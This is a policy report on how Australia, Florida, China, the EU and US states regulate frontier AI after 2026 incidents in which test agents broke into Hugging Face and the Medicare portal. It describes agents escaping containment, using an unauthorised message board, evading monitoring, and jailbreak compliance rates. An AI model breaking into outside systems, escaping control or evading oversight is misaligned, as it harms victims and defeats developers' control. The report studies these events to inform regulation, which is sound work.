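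On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Companies offering frontier models in Australia would have to control serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, or face "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, and a separate body would impose any penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government had not yet settled the size of the penalties, the start date or which models the law would cover. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

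It was unclear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law in the Medicare breach, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Many crimes require intent, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to break in. A government review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

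The parliamentary committee's final report added a protection for companies that report incidents. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could not use certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, but could still investigate independently and punish what they found. This resembles aviation's protection for people who report mistakes. The government's November announcement did not mention such a protection.

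A penalty for failing to report works only if someone else might discover the breach. Hugging Face discovered its own breach, but Services Australia did not. The evaluators with "employee-like access" that the committee proposed could see an incident that the victim had missed. Finding enough evaluators may be difficult. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would get qualified people, and the EU had the same problem when it tightened the rules for notified bodies.

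OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome compulsory reporting. Kwon said society's representatives should decide more "so we are not making all these decisions". The companies may have been sincere, since a clear rule would mean a careful company didn't have to guess what was expected of it. They also had commercial reasons to please the Australian government, because they had agreed to buy most of the computing power from large data centres that still needed approval.

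### The Florida lawsuit

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, as WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports. He also asked the court to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. No American licensing law required such approval, so part of the motion in effect asked a judge to create a licensing requirement for one company. The motion was still pending on 29 September, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

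The lawsuit dates from 1 June, before the breaches, and followed a review of the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. It alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, among other things. Uthmeier argues that under the state's consumer-protection statute he has to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). That would make an injunction easier to obtain. But the statute provides for injunctions that apply within Florida, so an order might not cover model development elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

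Eight attorneys general from other states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Engadget describes the case as a claim under consumer-protection laws, and it may have little to do with the breaches.

### Evaluation records as evidence

A victim of a breach that sued for negligence would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. Developers are generally not negligent for failing to prevent a danger that no reasonable company could have foreseen. American courts sometimes weigh care with a formula that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

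B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. The formula resembles the deterrence condition, but P is the chance of an accident rather than of punishment.

Suppose closer monitoring of a test would cost $100,000 and a breach would cost the victim $10 million. If the estimated chance of a breach, based on earlier tests, is 2%, the expected loss is $200,000 and the developer should pay for the monitoring. If the estimate is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $10,000 and it is reasonable to skip the monitoring. Records of earlier tests can therefore help either the victim or the developer, depending on the results and how the developer responded to them.

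| Record | Use to a claimant | Use to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account of behaviour that emerged in May | The danger was foreseeable | Little, unless it shows that staff responded sensibly |
| OpenAI's finding that its safeguards for public products would have flagged the attack | A precaution existed and OpenAI had not applied it | OpenAI protected its ordinary users |
| Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 runs | Anthropic could have looked sooner | Breaches were rare, and Anthropic searched for them thoroughly |

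The second record may be the most damaging to OpenAI. A claimant often struggles to show that a safer method was available at a reasonable cost, but OpenAI was already using one. The company could answer that a cyber test needs reduced safeguards, but that better explains why it let the models attempt attacks inside the test than why it failed to notice attacks outside it.

Product liability fits the Hugging Face attack less well. The claimant must show that a product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts usually apply this to products a company has sold or distributed, but the main model in the attack was for internal use. Florida's claims, by contrast, concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, so a victim might not recover the cost of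 investigating a breach that damaged nothing.

If a company can lose a lawsuit because of its test records, it may be tempted to test less or write less down. Florida's motion also quotes public warnings by OpenAI's leaders, which might make executives less candid. The law limits this temptation in two ways. A company can be negligent for failing to look for a danger it should have known about, so ignorance is not a safe defence. American courts also generally forbid claimants from using a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so OpenAI could improve its monitoring without admitting fault.

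### Whether liability would have prevented the breaches

Negligence law already applied to AI developers in the summer of 2026, but it did not prevent the breaches. A supporter of liability could argue that no court had yet explained what care an agent test requires, just as no court had explained a certifier's duties when TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP in 2004. A large award against one developer might make the rest more careful. But such an award could take years. The PIP victims waited 16 years for their first final compensation, while AI developers release new models every few months.

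The size of the harm is a bigger problem. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Suppose that preventing such breaches would have cost OpenAI about $180 million a year, as much as it now spends searching for old ones, and that a victim had a one in ten chance of noticing the breach, suing and winning. Damages would have to exceed $1.8 billion a year for the threat of lawsuits alone to make prevention worthwhile. Smaller damages would justify cheaper precautions, and the safeguards OpenAI already had may have been much cheaper. Even so, the Medicare breach shows the weakness Shavell identified, which is that victims can't sue over harm they don't know about.

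A licensing law might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. If it had required approval only before release, as the FDA does for risky medical devices, it would not have covered the internal research model that carried out the attack during a test. The law would have had to regulate how developers train and test models, and inspectors would have had to understand the warning signs in May better than OpenAI's staff did.

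### Whether the companies moved faster than the authorities

OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, the day after it traced the attack to its agents. When the FTC sent its subpoenas 12 weeks later, OpenAI had already published its report, let in outside investigators and paused training twice. Australia's law was still at least months away. On this evidence, people who trust companies to correct themselves are right that the developer acted first, and waiting for a regulator would have left the faults in place for longer.

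Their argument is weaker for the Medicare breach. Both the government's portal and OpenAI's tests had faults, and Services Australia could not repair a weakness it did not know about. Its staff confirmed the problem within four days of reading the email, but OpenAI had already held the information for at least four weeks. It could do so because notifying the authorities was voluntary, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged. In the United States, too, no general rule required developers to report dangerous behaviour by AI, although some states had narrower reporting duties.

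The authorities were slow partly because they had to start from nothing. The FAA, by contrast, already had the power to issue binding directives, and it issued one nine days after the Lion Air crash. The American government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Neither action is a model to copy, but a reporting duty would have been a much smaller step. If OpenAI had been required to notify victims within three days of identifying a breach, Services Australia would have been warned by mid-August.

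## Testing as a condition of market access: China's filing rules and the EU AI Act

China and the European Union both had AI laws in force when agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. Authorities in both places can keep a product off the market. Chinese officials test a public chatbot before it launches, whereas in the EU a developer tests its own model, releases it, and may have to answer the authorities' questions later.

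### China's tests for public chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Almost any public chatbot fits that description. The CAC can refuse a filing and shut down a service that launches without one, so in practice the rule is a form of licensing.

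The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but a provider that ignores it has little chance of completing the filing. It sets three tests for a service's answers.

| Test | Smallest allowed question bank | Smallest allowed sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
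| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. Some of the harmless questions must concern China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot that avoids those subjects altogether will fail. Providers must also have staff review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from their training data, and at least 96% must pass.

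The first test covers 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the state |
| Discrimination | 9 | Insulting an ethnic group |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Disclosing personal information |
| Unreliability in sensitive uses | 2 | Giving wrong medical information |

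The pass mark is an average, so a service can pass despite doing very badly on particular risks. The question bank needs only 20 questions on each of the 14 risks in the last three groups. That is 1% of a bank of 2,000, so about ten of them would appear in a sample of 1,000. A service could fail every question on ten of these risks and still give 900 acceptable answers, which is enough to pass. Officials might still reject it after their own tests.

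### Who checks the results

The provider writes the questions and runs the tests, or hires a firm to do so. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its question banks and its list of blocked keywords. Officials there try out the service before the national CAC makes the final decision. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had put batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects, to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of one AI company said that the company failed the first time without being given a clear explanation and that the process took months.

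The CAC is in a much stronger position than the company that certified PIP's breast implants, because it examines the product as well as the paperwork, and a provider that dislikes its decision cannot turn to a different regulator. But providers that aren't told why they failed will probably block more content than the rules require.

The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 346 by the end of March 2025 and more than 600 by November 2025. Companies that build an app on a model that has already been through the process can use a simpler registration. The CAC names the services it accepts but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot work out the rejection rate.

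Officials have punished providers that skipped the process or let their services produce banned content. In 2024 the authorities in Chongqing suspended the writing tool on one AI website for 15 days because it had generated illegal material. They ordered another company to stop offering ChatGPT through its site because it had not done a security assessment. In the first months of a national campaign that began in April 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products. The Interim Measures provide for warnings, correction orders and suspensions, while heavier penalties come from other laws. In 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of an AI companion app to prison for producing obscene material.

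### Severe hazards in the Chinese system

These cases mostly concern content, as does the standard. Its 31 risks do not include a model breaking into a computer network, helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The 2024 technical document that preceded the standard told providers to watch for some of these dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, but set no test for them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail but is not binding.

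Passing the content tests may be weak evidence that a model is safe from these other hazards. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison.

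The comparison is limited because CAISI is a government body assessing its country's main rival, and the models are now old. CAISI also ran copies of DeepSeek's models on its own computers, whereas the CAC reviews a complete service with its keyword lists and filters. This difference matters in practice because DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so people can run copies without the service's filters. China's filing rules apply to the public service and do not cover those copies.

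The rules also exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public. If an agent in a Chinese laboratory attacked an outside company during a test, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, laws against hacking might apply, but the filing rules would not have required anyone to examine the agent beforehand.

China could add tests for severe hazards more easily than the UK could give its AI Security Institute the power to block a release, because the CAC already has access to the services, a binding duty on providers, and a sanction that costs them money. But it would need different pass marks as well as different questions. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for insults or inaccurate advice, but a single full answer on how to make a dangerous pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster. The CAC would also need specialists who can tell whether such an answer would work,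 which people trained to judge political content cannot do.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers the hazards that China's standard leaves out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation among the dangers that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address. The Act calls these dangers "systemic risks" and presumes that a model poses them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

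The duties took effect in August 2025. EUbusiness notes that developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must run evaluations, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission while the model is still in development, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. These duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk, but the developer does not need approval before release.

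A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, decides what level of risk is acceptable, tests its model against that level and normally brings in outside evaluators. The company then sends a report, usually by the time of release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office does not have to approve the report.

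Signing is voluntary. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company to refuse. Meta must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. The Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more questions. This reward is modest, and if the Office examines signatories less closely because they have signed, it may miss the ones that don't keep their promises.

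The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026. If the breach had happened in Europe and met the Code's definition, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August. The report would have gone to the AI Office, but someone there would still have had to warn the victim.

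### What the Commission can do

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The main powers form a sequence.

| Article | Power | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request information | The company must supply documents and answer questions |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The AI Office or independent experts test it, with access to source code if needed |
| 93 | Require corrective measures | The company must comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
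| 101 | Impose a fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the information a company provides under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do so after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Before it demands access to the model, the Office may hold a structured discussion with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

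Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may also accept a promise from the developer and make it legally binding. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by agreeing to change their conduct. A binding promise could correct a problem much sooner than a contested fine, provided the Office knows enough to tell a useful promise from a vague one.

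A company can also be fined for obstructing an inquiry. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms, the maximum for ignoring a request for information or giving misleading answers is the same 3% of turnover or €15 million. The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, which is useful because a young developer could build a dangerous model before it has much revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

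Withdrawal could be even more expensive. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion and makes a fifth of its sales in the EU. The largest possible fine would be €600 million. If the Commission kept all the developer's models off the European market for six months, the lost sales would come to about €2 billion, more than three times the fine. Fines were also the smaller threat for Boeing and FirstEnergy.

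The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its formal powers if these are not enough. Such discussions can resolve misunderstandings quickly, but they can also delay a firm decision, as the NRC's talks with FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used its formal powers about three weeks after receiving them, when it sent out requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced the requests in an interview published on 26 August and said they had gone out that week. This fits the date of 24 August given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which cannot be right because they were already in the news three days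 earlier. Virkkunen also posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), so the later date may come from her post.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices") reports that the Commission asked how these companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they acted on outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data.

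The question about recommendations is especially useful because developers rarely publish how often they ignore outside findings. The Commission could use the answers to compare companies and ask for evidence that they fixed the problems.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the regulator, notes that the document's title was "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer a first request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for ignoring it. A company therefore has some room to delay, but if it hopes to keep selling in Europe for years, it has good reasons not to start by ignoring its regulator.

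On 9 October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, along with several Chinese companies that she did not identify, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Both American companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Euronews, cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). This is a small example of what enforcement adds, since an evaluator relying on voluntary cooperation could only ask again if it received poor documents.

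### Questions about the breaches

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the breaches themselves. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

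The Commission should in principle have known much of this already, because developers must report serious incidents, but accounts of what it knew seem to conflict. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of 'substantive enforcement'"). But Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

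Virkkunen's later account suggests that both were partly right. She confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A developer cannot report a breach it has not noticed, which raises the question of how thoroughly it must look.

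The Commission had received the companies' replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

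Formal proceedings could take years. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. AI developers might release several generations of models in that time. The Commission could also face political pressure to drop cases, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

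### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Before the Commission can punish anyone for the breaches, it may have to establish that the AI Act applies to them. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. This exclusion could cover most of the breaches, including the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from an unreleased model. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test, and some lawyers argue that it does not.

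A Commission official interpreted the rules differently, telling reporters that the Commission would not apply them during testing but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

On the official's reading, the Act begins to apply only when a model escapes, so it gives the developer no duty to build a secure test environment beforehand. This is a practical weakness, because the Commission could punish the consequences of poor containment but could not require better containment in advance, when it would do the most good.

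Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the breaches could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's wording gives this some support, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word would have little purpose if developers could ignore everything that happens before release.

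Lawyers on the other side can reasonably reply that the duty in Article 55 falls on companies that provide a model on the market, so it may require a developer to take account of dangers in development only for a model it goes on to sell. On that view, a research model that never leaves the company would fall outside the Act, however dangerous it was. A court could also distinguish between an unreleased model and one that was already on sale when the company used it in a test.

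The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception may not help the Commission much. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned to try out its agents on Hugging Face.

The timing of the breaches at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal also makes enforcement harder. They happened in June and July, after the duties had taken effect but before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission may find it easier to build a case on what the companies did from August onwards, including how they contained their models after the first attacks. OpenAI's further escape in September falls within that period.

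European lawmakers could settle the main question by requiring developers to contain dangerous models during testing, whether or not they intend to sell them. The rule would cover the stage at which the 2026 breaches happened. It would also extend the Act to companies' internal research, including research that never reaches a European customer. Developers outside the EU could fairly object to Brussels supervising that research, although an agent being tested elsewhere could still attack people in Europe.

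### Checking what developers report

Even where the Act clearly applies, the Commission gets most of its information from the companies it supervises. In November a group of organisations and researchers wrote to EU leaders about this problem. In Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check them. The letter's examples are how much computing power a developer has used and what its evaluations found.

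A developer could report that its model failed 95% of the steps needed to attack a network, without mentioning that it stopped each attempt after an hour or that the model succeeded far more often when given a day. Even if every figure in the report were correct, an official who read it carefully could underestimate the danger. The official would need to know to ask about the time limit, or run the test again with more time.

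Article 92 gives the AI Office the legal power to run that test, but the Office may not have enough staff to do it. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on other subjects, such as research and industrial policy. Christoph describes the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the November letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its estimate may be high, but the UK's institute already has about 100 staff and no enforcement duties.

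The European Commission has tried to bring in outside expertise. It appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser on these models. It also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, and it notes that one part of this work is evaluating AI agents. Contractors can provide skills faster than a public body can hire for them. But they may also work for the developers, so the Office needs enough specialists of its own to judge their work and spot conflicts of interest.

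The Office can learn some things without testing models itself. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model. These channels might reveal the kind of information that Boeing's employees had and the FAA lacked. According to Mondaq, the Office can also inspect premises and interview people when a developer builds a product, such as a chatbot, on its own model. An inspector could compare the developer's published results with the original records, much as an auditor at PIP could have compared gel purchases with the number of implants.

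These methods work best when an official already suspects something. If a developer wrongly believes that its model is safe, there may be no worried employee and no inconsistent record, and only a competent independent test is likely to reveal the problem. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. It could demand access that the UK and American institutes have to negotiate, but it had not yet shown that it could use that access as well as they do.

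## American state laws and federal bills: audits, penalties and licensed auditors

From 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, something the EU leaves to its voluntary Code of Practice. The rest of the Illinois law closely follows those of California and New York, and all three states rely mainly on disclosure. None of them can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or fine it more than $3 million for a single violation. Bills in Congress would go further, but the leading one would also override much of what the states have done.

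### Three similar state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. She thought the original imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 that July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its audit requirement as unique among the three laws.

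The comparison below relies on California's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* as introduced in January 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 |
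| Who has the full duties | Developers that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Same | Same, plus an edited audit report |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
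| Who verifies compliance | No outside auditor required | No outside auditor required | An auditor the developer hires |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to stop an unsafe release | None | None | None |

The laws concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

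Unlike China's standard, the state laws set no tests or pass marks. A developer's framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it responds to the danger, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer is then legally required to follow the framework, but it still chooses what to promise. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, but the law did not require the company to keep that pledge.

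The state laws are clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a developer uses internally. A framework must cover the risks from these models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The laws can therefore cover a research model that is never sold, if it is large enough.

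New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to build or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement differs from safety licensing because the statement mainly identifies the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and neither text lets officials refuse it because a model is unsafe. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York may add to these requirements, because the new office in its Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting rules.

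California had considered stronger measures, including third-party audits and a compulsory "kill switch" for some AI, according to the law firm Steptoe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the narrower approach. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable if the disclosures include the events that matter most.

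### Which incidents developers must report

All three laws use the same narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

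The breaches at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal may have met none of these definitions. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for a duty to report the Hugging Face attack is that the agents communicated on a board OpenAI had not authorised, during a test of hacking rather than of deception. OpenAI could reply that using an unauthorised board is not the same as deceiving anyone. New York's 72-hour deadline would apply only if the event counted as an incident.

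A report might not have helped the victims either. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them to other parts of government but has no duty under SB 53 to warn the owner of a compromised system. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The office will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in January 2027.

A developer that trains a frontier model but has revenue of $500 million or less must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models. But the main penalty sections of all three laws apply only to large developers, so the laws set no fine for a smaller company that hides an incident.

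California can also learn of problems from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they warn the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They can sue an employer that retaliates, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints and report these to directors at least quarterly, except that a complaint accusing a director does not go to that director. Such protection could have helped Boeing's engineers, but it works only if someone inside the company recognises the hazard.

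### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. Fortune reported that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as posing a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by any model at that risk level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

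The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so a watchdog that finds a breach cannot take the case to court.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a framework that the developer wrote. A developer that leaves a threshold vague can later argue for the reading that suits it. A state could reduce the problem by requiring measurable thresholds, or by having someone check the framework for ambiguity before the developer relies on it. The laws already require developers to publish their frameworks, which let an outside group notice the discrepancy.

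### What a million-dollar penalty deters

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $40 billion. Its framework requires another month of work on safeguards before it releases a new model. Releasing the model a month early would add $200 million to its profit.

| | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty in California | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| Maximum in New York or Illinois for a later violation | $3 million | 0.0075% |
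| Extra profit from releasing a month early (assumed) | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's usual maximum | $1.2 billion | 3% |

The developer takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Even if California were certain to catch it and impose the maximum penalty for one violation, the company would still be $199 million better off. A fine of $1.2 billion would remove the incentive to release early if the chance of paying it were above one in six.

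The number of violations could change the result considerably, but none of the three laws defines a violation. If a court counted each day of early release as a separate violation, the penalty for 30 days would be up to $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. Both sums are less than the assumed profit. A developer that also made false statements or failed to file reports would face further penalties.

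The calculation also leaves out the consequences of a public case. Johnson's study of workplace safety found that employers respond strongly to bad publicity, and customers might leave a developer after learning that it had ignored its own safety rules. Evidence from the state's case could also help victims sue. The assumed profit is uncertain too, since an early release that caused serious harm could cost the company far more than it gained. However, 3% is the most the EU can normally impose, and regulators often settle for less.

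A $1 million penalty is more effective when compliance is cheap. If a safety framework costs $500,000 to write and publish, a developer has a financial reason to comply when the chance of paying the penalty exceeds one half. That chance should be high, because anyone can check whether the framework is on the company's website. The state laws therefore seem able to make large developers disclose their safety practices, but far less able to make them accept an expensive delay.

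### What an Illinois auditor can find

Illinois requires an annual outside audit to help reveal when a developer has not followed its framework. The auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, describe any important departures, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements.

The auditor has a right to see material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unedited versions of published documents, which is better access than METR had at OpenAI. But the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but they could make complicated records harder to check.

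The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and the auditor's report. It can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it sends the edited report to the state. The developer may make the same deletions even when officials ask for access. An official may therefore have to judge a serious finding without seeing its technical details.

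The law penalizes a developer for failing to have an audit, but not simply for getting a bad result. However, an auditor's report that the developer broke its own framework would give the attorney general evidence of a violation. Compared with a voluntary test, this is a real step towards enforcement. Its weakness is that the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is safe, even if the framework permits the release of a model that succeeds in half of its simulated cyberattacks. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX had the same weakness.

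The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to American securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The comparison is useful, but investors mainly risk their own money, whereas an AI model can harm people who never bought it.

Illinois has partly addressed auditors' conflicts of interest. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can still replace an auditor it considers too strict. Illinois has not adopted the random assignment and backchecks of the Gujarat reform.

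### Verifiers and registered auditors in California

Illinois will require audits without approving auditors in advance. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that govern auditors but do not require a frontier developer to hire one.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state does | Designates expert organisations to assess AI risks | Keeps a public register of AI auditors |
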